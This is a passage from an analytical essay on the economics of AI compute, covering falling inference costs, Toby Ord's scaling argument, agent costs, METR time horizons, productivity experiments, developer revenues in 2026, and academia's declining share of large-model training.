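| GPT-4 on MMLU | $37.50 (March 2023) | $0.18, Gemini 2.0 Flash (February 2025) | 210-fold in 23 months |
| GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond | $37.50 (March 2023) | $0.12, Phi 4 (December 2024) | 310-fold in 21 months |
| GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond | $7.50 (May 2024) | $0.12, Phi 4 (December 2024) | 63-fold in 7 months |

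Across six benchmarks, the fitted rates of price decline ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The highest appears to be the one in the table's last row, which extrapolates seven months of data to a full year. The fitted rate for matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond is 40-fold a year, but the actual prices in the table fell about 27-fold a year. GPT-4 scored only 33% on that test, where guessing gives 25%, so a cheap model did not have to be very good to match it.

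Price per token is misleading when models use different numbers of tokens. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), a study from Neil Thompson's group at MIT, therefore calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark. It multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest available price, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025, and estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell. It left out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score.

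The cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on AIME. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software faults, it fell 4.7-fold, but the 90% interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the cost may not have fallen at all. Costs fell much faster for higher scores. On GPQA Diamond, the cost fell 31-fold a year for models in the top group but only 1.7-fold for those in the bottom group.

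These rates are more believable than those in Epoch AI's older series because they account for the long outputs of reasoning models. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) calls that series less than ideal evidence, partly because developers may have trained their models to do well on the benchmarks it uses. It estimates that the cost of a given capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year, the same range as in the MIT study.

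In one example it gives, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025 to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 on its low reasoning setting reached the same score with about 5 million. The total cost fell only about threefold, so each GPT-5.2 token must have cost nearly three times as much, and a comparison of token prices would have shown an increase. A threefold fall in eight months is about fivefold a year, at the lower end of the range.

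### Hardware, methods and competition

Gundlach and colleagues also estimated what caused prices to fall. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model for free and run it, so sellers have to charge roughly what the computation costs them. The researchers used the price trend for these models to measure technical progress, and attributed the faster fall in prices across all models to growing competition. They then divided the open-weight trend by the improvement in hardware to estimate the contribution of better methods.

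| Annual factor | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Methods | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Competition | 1.15 | 2.5 |
| All three multiplied | 5.3 | 11.7 |

On a logarithmic scale, methods account for about 70% of the fall in cost on GPQA Diamond and just under half on AIME. The study's hardware factor is slightly too high. Its source found that performance per dollar improved by 30% a year, a factor of 1.3, but the study treated this as a 30% fall in cost, a factor of 1.43. With 1.3, the contribution of methods rises to a factor of about 3.5.

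The choice of models matters more. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model instead of only those that offered good value, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell just 1.2-fold a year, less than hardware improvements alone should have achieved. They suggest that the other models' developers had different aims, such as speed. This is reasonable, but it means the threefold rate applies to buyers who keep switching to the best-value model. Even for them, the rate on GPQA Diamond is uncertain, with a 90% interval of 1.5- to 6.8-fold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the threefold estimate half the weight in its own figure for efficiency progress and notes that it is close to the rate for training.

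Prices fall more slowly for buyers who stay in the same class of model. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that token prices halved every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, equivalent to 1.9-fold and 1.6-fold declines per year. The models in each class also improved, so buyers got part of the gain as better answers rather than lower prices.

### The rising price of the best score

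While it became cheaper to match old benchmark scores, the cost of running the record-holding model on a benchmark rose between 3- and 18-fold a year, according to Gundlach and colleagues. As with training, both trends can hold at once, because each new record takes so much more inference that the total cost rises even though each token is cheaper.

Running a model can be very expensive in extreme cases. In late 2024, OpenAI's o3 on its highest setting cost about $3,000 per visual puzzle in the ARC-AGI benchmark. Running all of SWE-bench Verified has cost thousands of dollars with some models, or several dollars for each of its roughly 500 problems. Token prices do not always fall with newer models. The newsletter Natural 20 (2026) reported that OpenAI priced GPT-5.5 at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens in April 2026, twice as much as GPT-5.4, released about six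 weeks earlier. The Pro version cost six times as much as GPT-5.5.

Gundlach and colleagues estimated how much progress came from higher spending by comparing the growth in scores with and without an adjustment for cost. On GPQA Diamond, the scores of the good-value models rose only about half as fast at constant cost. Spending mattered much less on SWE-bench Verified and AIME, where record scores rose 12% and 14% faster than cost-adjusted ones. These percentages are rough because only five to seven models set the records on each benchmark, but the contrast with GPQA Diamond is large.

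### Ord's argument that reasoning is running out of room

The philosopher Toby Ord has made the most detailed recent case that rising compute costs will slow progress. In a series of essays, he argues that developers have moved from scaling that they pay for once to scaling that someone has to pay for every time a model is used, and that both kinds need exponentially more compute for steady gains.

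He thinks reinforcement learning helps mainly by enabling a model to make good use of longer outputs, so a developer who pays for more of this training must also pay for more tokens per answer to get the benefit.

He also argues that reinforcement learning gives a poor return in itself. His evidence is the o1 announcement, which had one chart for computation per answer and another for reinforcement learning. A hundredfold increase in computation per answer raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in training raised it from about 33% to 66%. The second slope is roughly half the first, so the same gain takes twice as many factors of ten:

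100² = 10,000 times the training compute

The readings are approximate. Taken literally, a gain of 33 points per hundredfold increase in compute implies that a 60-point gain requires about 4,300 times as much compute. Ord found broadly consistent results in the training curve for o3 and in comparisons between o1, o3 and GPT-5.

Ord does not expect progress to stop. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), he estimates that adding compute will be about half as important to AI progress as it has been since 2020. Companies would still divide their compute among pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference, perhaps in a ratio of 3:1:2. He also allows that a new form of scaling might replace the present ones, just as successive technologies kept Moore's law going.

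On 16 February 2026, he said he expected "a bit of slowdown this year, though not necessarily much", and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". Developers could still increase reinforcement learning about tenfold before it used as much compute as pretraining, and then perhaps tenfold again. Much more computing capacity was also on the way. He added that benchmarks might miss part of the problem. A test that ignores cost will keep showing progress if developers keep spending more on each attempt, and reinforcement learning works only for skills with results that a computer can check.

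### How strong the argument is

In its reply, Epoch AI agrees that longer outputs account for much of the gain from reinforcement learning, but argues that the cost does not stay high. At the fastest rate of decline, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it will cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. Costs fall because smaller models learn from the outputs of larger ones (distillation), models learn to reason more concisely, and engineers find ways to produce each token with less computation.

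The fall in prices is a good reply where existing abilities are concerned. At 5- to 10-fold a year, it cancels a hundredfold increase in the cost of an answer in two to three years. But it does not make new records cheaper, and anyone who needs the best model always pays the launch price. The MIT figures support Ord on this point, since the cost of record scores rose at least threefold a year. Epoch AI also concedes that prices may fall more slowly in future, because a model can probably become too small to work well as an agent, and distilled models seem to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere.

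The figure of 10,000 is the weakest part of Ord's argument. As Epoch AI points out, OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, and the slopes are based on a few data points. Training methods can also change the slope. In one comparison, the better of two methods gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute, although at much smaller scales than o1 or o3. Reinforcement learning was a small part of OpenAI's training costs at the time, so the company had little reason to make it efficient.

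The MIT study gives a further reason for doubt. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the spending effect was small in mathematics and programming because reinforcement learning had improved models in these areas without directly raising the cost of running them. If so, the benefits of reinforcement learning do not come only through longer answers. However, they did not test this explanation.

So far there is no sign of a slowdown. Epoch AI's capability index was still rising at a steady 14 points a year in early November 2026. This is compatible with Ord's forecast, which allowed for little slowing before 2027. Developers also had much more capacity for reasoning. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated in November that the world's chips could run 4.6 times as much agent work as a year earlier, although their raw computing power had grown only 2.6-fold. That is enough for 4.6 times as many tokens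 per request if the number of users and requests stays the same, and for a smaller multiple if either grows.

Whether customers will pay for more reasoning depends on what they gain from it. A subscriber who pays $20 a month is unlikely to pay $2,000 for answers that take 100 times the computation, but a company might if the answers replace a week of an engineer's work.

### What agents cost

Agents, which carry out a task over many steps by writing code and using other software, can use far more tokens than a chatbot. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. That comes to $600,000 a year, assuming 250 working days. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. OpenAI's actual costs are presumably lower, because list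 prices include its profit.

For this money, the agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to serve models. Failures raise the cost of a finished task. If an attempt costs $20 and 46% of attempts succeed, each success costs about $43, plus the time someone spends checking which attempts succeeded.

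Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that the value of researchers' usage at list prices had recently been doubling about once a month. At that rate, it would increase 4,000-fold in a year, from the $2,400 per researcher per day reported in November to almost $10 million. This growth rate will have to fall soon, just as the one in "AI and compute" did.

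Ord also thinks the cost of agents may be rising faster than the length of the tasks they can do, but he describes the available data as weak evidence of a noisy trend.

Reliable work may be especially expensive. Ord's simplest model assumes that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, with the task's length measured by how long a person would take. In an example he discusses with the economist Basil Halperin, an agent completes 70-minute tasks half the time, at $100 per attempt. The same agent would complete one-minute tasks 99% of the time, because 0.99⁷⁰ is about 0.5, and each would cost a 70th as much, or $1.43. Doing the 70-minute task with 99% reliability would take a much better agent. It is unclear how much better, because a later analysis by Gus Hamilton found that the chance of failure falls as a task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of the length of task an agent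 can do with 99% reliability differ from METR's by a factor of 20.

### Will cheap models catch up?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that even if the best results keep getting more expensive, most people will eventually have AI nearly as good as that of a few rich companies. They start from the same diminishing returns as the 2020 paper. If each increase in compute brings less improvement, spending far more than everyone else eventually brings almost no advantage.

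They compare a developer who always spends $1,000 on a training run with one who starts at $1,000 and spends 3.57 times as much each year. Cheaper hardware (1.4-fold a year) and better methods (2.8-fold) help both equally. The loss of each model follows a scaling law:

loss = 1,070 × compute^−0.155 + 1.7

The small developer's effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year and the large developer's 14-fold. Both losses approach the floor of 1.7, so the gap between them first widens and then closes. With their starting price of 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, the formula gives these results:

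| Years | Spending of the large developer | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.20 (the maximum) |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 |
| 20 | $114 trillion | 0.01 |

After ten years, the large developer spends 340,000 times as much, but its advantage is less than half the maximum. The spending in the last row would take most of the world's economic output, but the conclusion does not depend on spending that much, because Gundlach and colleagues found that the gap would change little if spending stopped growing after five years.

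The same reasoning applies to running models, and the gap closes faster. Developers enlarge a model and its training data together, so a user who can afford to run a model ten times as large gets one trained with about 100 times the compute. A user with a fixed budget per token can therefore eventually run the best model there is.

A small gap in loss can mean a large gap in usefulness, as the comparison of GPT-4o and o1 showed. Gundlach and colleagues are uncertain whether the argument holds for models that learn from their own output rather than from human text. They also doubt that it holds in competitive situations, where a slightly better model may win almost every time.

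*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, showed that whether two models' scores converge depends on the measure. If the measure has a maximum, the scores eventually converge because both models get close to it. Without a maximum, they converge only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow.

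The length of the tasks an agent can do has no maximum. An agent that has to get every step right, and fails at each with probability ε, has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 0.69/ε steps. The hypothetical example below compares a cheap model with an expensive one that makes half as many errors.

| | Cheap model: errors per step | Expensive model: errors per step | Gap in accuracy | Steps completed half the time |
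|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5 points | 69 and 139 |
| Later | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.05 points | 693 and 1,386 |

The gap in accuracy between cheap and expensive models shrinks to a tenth of its size, while the gap in the length of task they can complete grows tenfold. The cheap model will soon be good enough for a user who checks its work every few steps, but not for one who wants to hand over a whole project. Cheap models are already good enough for chess against people, since a program on a budget smartphone can beat the world champion.

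The evidence from prices is mixed. In the MIT price study, a model that cost $0.10 to run on AIME did about as well as a $1.00 model from three months earlier, but on GPQA Diamond, cheaper models improved more slowly than the best ones. In the 2025 paper, the gap on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, narrowed at a constant price per token but appeared to stay the same or widen when models were compared by size.

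By late 2026, open-weight models were close behind the leading models. In October, Epoch AI estimated that they trailed by six to seven months in cybersecurity. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models on general benchmarks, and Amazon's Ergo about six. A 2024 estimate was about a year, so the lag may have shortened, although the methods differ.

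A short lag helps users who can wait, but it does not confirm the theory. If the leading models gain 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, models that stay three months behind will always trail by 3.5 points. The companies behind the best open-weight models are also not meek in the paper's sense, because they do not train on a small, fixed budget. Their success shows that a developer can stay close to the leading models without building one, but not that someone with $1,000 will eventually catch up.

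## Benchmark error and economic value as measures of return

Whether a cost is unsustainable depends on what the money brings in. In their 2021 article, Thompson and colleagues argued that if training costs are too high, total costs must be too. But training costs are too high only if they exceed what the model earns or saves. They projected costs in dollars, but they measured the return as a lower error rate on fixed tests and never estimated what that would be worth to anyone.

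### Why value need not follow the error rate

A small fall in error rate can make a product worth using. Suppose a clerk processes invoices without mistakes for $1 each, and a mistake costs $50 to correct. Free software that gets 2.2% of invoices wrong would cost $1.10 per invoice in corrections, which is more than the clerk costs. At an error rate of 1.8%, corrections would cost $0.90 per invoice, so the software would save $0.10 on each one. An industry that processes a billion invoices a year would save $100 million.

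With a compute exponent of 9, cutting the error rate from 2.2% to 1.8% takes six times the compute. That is a poor investment if the return is only 0.4 percentage points, but a very good one if it means a training run costs $6 million instead of $1 million. The earlier improvement from 5% to 2.2% would have taken about 1,600 times the compute and saved no money by itself.

A general model can also spread its training cost over many uses. In their 2021 article, Thompson and colleagues considered this possibility as meta-learning, in which one system learns from varied data and then serves many purposes. They thought meta-learning was far from fulfilling its promise, because even small changes made image classifiers perform badly. In one experiment, showing familiar objects in new poses nearly halved accuracy. Language models have since become the kind of system they doubted. One model can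 translate a letter, summarise a contract and write a program, so a $500 million training run that serves 1,000 kinds of task has to earn an average of only $500,000 from each to cover its cost.

Some of those tasks were not on the old tests. None of the five benchmarks in the 2020 projections tested whether a model could write software, so learning to do so would not have raised a model's score on them. Forecasters also could not have fitted a useful cost curve to this ability in advance, because fitting one requires models that succeed at least some of the time.

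### The supermarket that dropped a better model

Better accuracy can also be worth less than it costs. Thompson and colleagues describe a large European supermarket chain that abandoned a deep learning system for predicting which products customers would buy. The system was markedly better than the chain's previous methods, but executives judged that it would cost too much to train and run.

The article gives neither the costs nor the expected savings, so the gap between them is unknown. But the decision makes sense for this kind of model. A sales forecast is valuable only if it reduces waste or empty shelves, and the chain had to recover the whole cost from its own shops. Shopping habits and prices change, so it probably also had to retrain the model often, and training can dominate the total cost of such models, according to the article.

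The case supports the claim that deep learning was too expensive for some users. It also gives a good reason not to measure the return by accuracy, since the executives rejected the more accurate system. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and entrepreneur quoted alongside the article, made a related point: "deploying a system takes more than doing well on a test set".

### A small example with long tasks

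Error rates matter most in long tasks that a single mistake can spoil. The hypothetical agent in the table below starts with an error rate of 10% per step. This rate falls with an exponent of 5, which the ImageNet experiments of Hestness and colleagues imply. In the last column, the agent also reviews each step. It misses its mistakes at the same rate as it makes them, and corrects the rest.

| Compute | Errors per step | Steps completed 80% of the time, without review | Steps completed 80% of the time, with review |
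|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2 | 22 |
| 10 | 6.3% | 3 | 56 |
| 100 | 4.0% | 5 | 141 |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 9 | 354 |

A thousandfold increase in compute raises the share of correct steps from 90% to 97.5%. The agent can then complete tasks four times as long without review, or 16 times as long with it, though the gain would look like slow progress on a benchmark that tests single steps.

Measuring performance by task length does not remove the diminishing returns, however. Without review, the length of task an agent can complete is roughly proportional to one divided by the error rate, which is how Thompson and colleagues defined performance, so the exponent stays at about 5. Review helps because a mistake survives only if the agent both makes it and misses it. At first this happens in 10% × 10% = 1% of steps. If the agent makes and misses mistakes half as often, the length of task quadruples,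 and the exponent falls to 2.5. Real agents probably gain less from review, since whatever caused a mistake may also keep the agent from noticing it.

### METR's time horizons

METR measures this kind of progress directly with the 50% time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced. The 50% horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length means how long the task takes a person with relevant expertise, not how long the model runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also reports an 80% horizon, which is shorter because the model must succeed more often.

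The 50% horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks by November 2026, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

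Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier models grows fivefold a year and its cost grows 3.5-fold. Measured by task length, the return has therefore grown faster than the cost of a training run. Better methods, longer outputs and a lot of research spending also contributed to the growth in task length, so this comparison does not measure the return on training compute alone. Task length is also an imperfect measure of economic value, because a task that is ten times as long is not necessarily worth ten times as much.

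The exact horizons are very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks that long and often had to guess how long they would take a person. A note by METR (2026) suggests that correcting for errors in these human times could lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, although it could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

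The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend with different assumptions about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more capable people, which the recalculation did not test.

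Multiplying task length by the same factor also does not always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rose with task length between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the early part of METR's trend look more impressive than it was, but affects the recent part less, because difficulty rises steadily with length for longer tasks.

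For economic value, the most important limitation is the choice of tasks. METR mostly uses software tasks with results that can be checked, and models do worse when success depends on judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving at such work. METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while those of a year earlier had been "clearly below" it.

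Data from inside AI companies also suggest that METR's horizons overstate what agents can do in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with the tasks that agents completed at OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those observed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. Naam's figures imply that OpenAI's agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes.

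The size of this gap is debatable, because Naam derived the extrapolated horizons from Epoch AI's capability index instead of measuring them. Some of the tasks employees gave the agents may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. But a gap this large is hard to explain away entirely. METR's trend is good evidence of fast progress on well-defined software tasks, but it should not be used to estimate how much of a company's work AI can take over.

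### Experiments with models of different sizes

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), Yale economist Ali Merali measured the value of compute by giving professionals models trained with different amounts of it. In the first experiment, 300 translators completed 1,800 tasks, each with one of 13 models or without AI. Merali found that using a model with ten times the training compute made translators 12.3% faster, raised their grades by 0.18 standard deviations, and increased their earnings per minute by 16.1%. Less skilled translators gained four times as much as the others.

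The second experiment, in Merali (2025), *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, had more than 500 participants. They were consultants, data analysts and managers, and each did tasks from their own profession, such as revising a financial report or analysing the results of a trial. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average. Merali randomly assigned participants to one of 13 models or to a control group. Participants earned $15 for each acceptable piece of work, and another $15 if experienced professionals rated it at least 5 out of 7.

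Having a model raised basic earnings per minute by 81%, which reflects faster work, and raised the average grade from 3.32 to 3.91. With bonuses included, earnings rose from $0.73 to $1.79 a minute. The benefit was much smaller for tasks that involved other software, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, but participants could only use the models through a simple chat window.

Better models helped less than that. Each additional year of model progress reduced the time per task by about 8%. A tenfold increase in training compute reduced it by about 6%, but this estimate is so imprecise that it is compatible with no effect (p ≈ 0.31). Merali attributes a little over half of the yearly gain to compute and the rest to better methods. Even apart from the imprecision, this division is doubtful because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so a regression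 on compute alone attributes some of the effect of better methods to compute.

Taken at face value, the 6% figure implies a compute exponent of about 38, far above the 9 that worried Thompson and colleagues. Halving the time per task through compute alone would take more than 11 tenfold increases. The return can still be high, because many people can use the same model. Suppose a million professionals, each costing their employer $100,000 a year, use a model for half of their work. Saving 6% of that time is worth $3,000 per person, or $3 billion a year. Raising the cost of a training run from $50 million to $500 million would then be easy to justify, even if the developer received only a quarter of the savings and had to cover the cost of running the model from that share.

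Merali also found that people failed to use much of what the better models could do. When the models worked alone on analysis and writing tasks, ten times the compute raised their grades by 0.51 points, and the best models averaged more than 6 out of 7. People working with AI averaged about 4.35, regardless of how capable their model was. They improved the work of weaker models but made the work of the strongest ones worse. With the best models, many participants could have earned the bonus by submitting the model's answer unchanged.

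The return on extra compute was therefore close to zero when measured by the quality of assisted work, but substantial when measured by the quality of the model's own work. So customers who let a model do a whole task may gain much more from a better model than customers who use it as an assistant, if the model is reliable enough.

Merali's forecast for the whole economy is less convincing. He estimates that continued progress could raise US productivity by about 20% over ten years:

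19.9% of tasks affected × 175% gain on those tasks × 57% share of labour in costs ≈ 20%

The input to the formula should be the proportion of labour cost saved, which cannot exceed 100%, but the 175% is a rise in output per minute. Producing 2.75 times as much per minute saves 64% of the time, and using 64% in the formula gives about 7%. The forecast also depends on the 8% yearly gain continuing for years.

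### What developers earn

Revenue is a better measure of value than a test score because customers decide what a model is worth to them, but it leaves out any value they get beyond the price they pay. Anthropic's prospectus, the document it published before selling shares to the public, shows how fast its revenue grew in 2026. The figures below come from Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, and Rijo. The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

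| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | −$1.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | −13% | 19% | 15% |

The adjusted margin excludes pay in shares and non-cash charitable contributions. Paying staff in shares is a real cost to a company's owners, so the unadjusted figures are a stricter test. Without the adjustments, Anthropic lost about $1.3 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in nine months, so it nearly covered all its operating costs, including research and training for future models. Its operations also brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of the year.

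Of the $80.7 billion net loss for the same half-year, $72.4 billion was an accounting charge. It arose because Anthropic had issued notes that investors could convert into shares, and these became more valuable as the company did. The charge is therefore weak evidence of whether Anthropic's models pay for themselves.

In the third quarter, Anthropic took in about $184 million a day. One day's revenue would have paid for the nine-figure experiment that Pesenti thought nobody could afford. Much of the revenue growth came from existing customers, who were spending on average about nine times as much as a year earlier. According to Rijo, some 250 customers had each brought Anthropic more than $10 million over the previous 12 months.

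OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to Landymore's *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026). This figure combines income from active subscriptions with a projection of customers' usage over a year, so it is not directly comparable with Anthropic's reported revenue. More than 100 million people were paying for ChatGPT by early December, according to the Chinese business article *OpenAI被困在增长里* (虎嗅网, 2026).

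### Losses, slower growth and returns not yet earned

A company can have high revenue and still lose a great deal of money. Landymore puts OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter at $13.5 billion, more than Anthropic's total operating losses since its founding. 虎嗅网 puts OpenAI's revenue that quarter at about $10 billion and Anthropic's at 1.7 times as much. OpenAI was therefore spending roughly $2.35 for every dollar it earned. 虎嗅网 also reports that OpenAI expected to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, 80% more than it had forecast at the start of the year, and another $40 billion in 2027.

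OpenAI's revenue also stopped growing, at least for a while. It had risen by about 50% between the second and third quarters. In October, the company reportedly expected annualised revenue of at least $70 billion by the end of the year, but November's figure was about the same as September's and nearly 20% below its internal target. People familiar with the company mainly blamed the poor reception of its latest model, GPT-6.2.

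Two months is too short to establish a trend, and OpenAI said that its advertising business was growing fast. Still, customers did not reject GPT-6.2 for a lack of intelligence. Sam Altman called it very smart on the day it came out, but admitted that OpenAI had a lot of work to do to make its models easier to use. Some early testers strongly disliked it. A benchmark score can therefore overstate the value of a new model as well as understate it.

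Anthropic's growth slowed too, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Nolan reports that price reductions and discounts cost it about $600 million of revenue between the two quarters. Such competition benefits customers but makes it harder for developers to recover the cost of a model. Anthropic also depends heavily on its five largest customers, which provided about a quarter of its revenue, or some $8 billion, in the first nine months of the year.

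A developer's revenue also does not prove that its business customers gain from AI, because they may be paying for experiments that they will later abandon, as the supermarket chain did.

A tool can work well without raising a company's profits. If an employee finishes a report 8% faster, profits rise only if the employer puts the saved time to use. If competitors adopt the same tools, the savings may go to consumers through lower prices. The tool is still valuable in that case, but its value does not appear in the accounts of the company that pays for it.

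In *“钱”途未卜？*, 卓 and 陈 (2026) relay Bloomberg's point that the enormous spending on AI assumes leading developers will turn their technology into lasting income. When news of OpenAI's flat revenue came out on 4 December, Nvidia's shares fell 7.8%, because slower growth at developers would reduce demand for its chips.

Share prices suggest how much growth investors expect. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its offering price. Its shares were about 45% higher on 4 December, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). That values the company at around $2.2 trillion, 32 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Investors who pay this price are counting on revenue several times today's and a healthy profit from it.

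OpenAI is more vulnerable to disappointing results because it needs outside money to operate at its present scale. It was trying to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and, according to Landymore, was struggling to do so even after lowering the target. The full amount would cover only half the cash it expects to use in 2027. If investors lose confidence, OpenAI might have to spend less on compute even while its models are still improving.

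## Whether universities were priced out

Universities have no revenue from models to pay for a $500 million training run, so rising compute costs could push them out of leading AI research long before those costs stopped progress in the field. As recently as 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto set off the deep learning boom with AlexNet.

### The prediction and its first test

*The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) explained the mechanism with a simple model in which a group's research output depends on its knowledge, skills, materials, equipment and effort. Until 2012, nearly all AI researchers used ordinary processors, so they competed mainly on ideas. When results began to depend on large numbers of specialised chips, the organisations that had them gained an advantage.

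To test this, Ahmed and Wahed collected 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences held between 2000 and 2019. Ten were AI conferences, and the other 47 covered subjects that deep learning had barely affected, such as software engineering. They treated 2012 as the start of a natural experiment because AlexNet's success that year had surprised almost everyone. They used publication patterns at the other conferences to estimate how many papers each group would have had at the AI conferences if deep learning had not taken off, and compared that estimate with the actual number.

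| Group | Change in papers per AI conference per year | Change when co-authors share the credit |
|---|---|---|
| 46 large technology companies | +44 | +22 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40 | +18 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | no clear change | −6 |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | no clear change | −6 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14 | −12 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −6 | −7 |

The middle column counts a paper in full for every group with an author on it. This inflates the gains at the top, because companies greatly increased their joint work with the top 50 universities. The last column avoids this problem and shows losses for every group of universities below the top 50. A minus sign means that a group published fewer papers than it would have been expected to without deep learning, not necessarily fewer than before 2012.

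The shift itself is well supported. Ahmed and Wahed found no effect when they repeated the analysis for software engineering conferences or with a false break date of 2009. It is less clear how much of the shift was due to compute. Deep learning also raised the value of large private datasets and of scientists who knew the new methods, and the same companies and elite universities had more of both. Ahmed and Wahed's evidence on compute in particular is much weaker, because it comes from comparing the words that different groups used in their papers.

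The best-known universities gained almost as much as the technology companies, partly by working with those companies, so the results don't show that universities as a whole were priced out by 2019.

In a 2019 addition to "AI and compute", OpenAI advised policymakers to consider increasing funding for academic AI research, because some of that research was becoming more computationally intensive and therefore more expensive.

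### Who trains the largest models

Neil Thompson told MIT Sloan in 2023 that his research showed academics were getting priced out. In that research, published in *Science*, he, Ahmed and Wahed found that companies produced 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. Across 20 benchmarks, companies working alone or with universities held the record 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% of the time from 2020.

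Industry's share of papers rose much less than its share of the largest models. At leading AI conferences, 22% of papers had an author from industry in 2000 and 38% in 2020. University researchers were still writing most of the papers when they had almost stopped building the largest models.

Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, found the same change in a dataset of 650 notable models. Among the quarter of models that used the most compute for their time, the share produced by university laboratories fell from around 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s. The largest language-style model from a university-led team, the protein model ProtT5-XXL, ran on a US government supercomputer and still used less than 1% of the compute of industry's largest.

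The newest count is even more lopsided toward companies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists 95 notable models for 2025. Companies produced 87 of them, universities produced one, and companies and universities produced five together. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the same dataset contains no university models for 2024.

These counts depend on which models Epoch AI considers notable. One of its criteria is setting a new record, which favours whoever has the most compute. The gap also has causes other than money. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that large training runs need specialised engineers, whom universities rarely employ, and that academics often have little interest in small improvements to a well-explored method. But a preference for other topics can hardly explain a fall from 65% to 10% within about a decade. The prediction was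 correct about training leading models.

Universities also lost people. In North America, 21% of new AI PhDs went to industry in 2004 and almost 70% in 2020, according to the *Science* article. This may have begun to change. The number of new AI PhDs in the US and Canada rose by 22% between 2022 and 2024, and the new graduates took jobs in academia, according to a summary of the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026).

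### The hardware academics have

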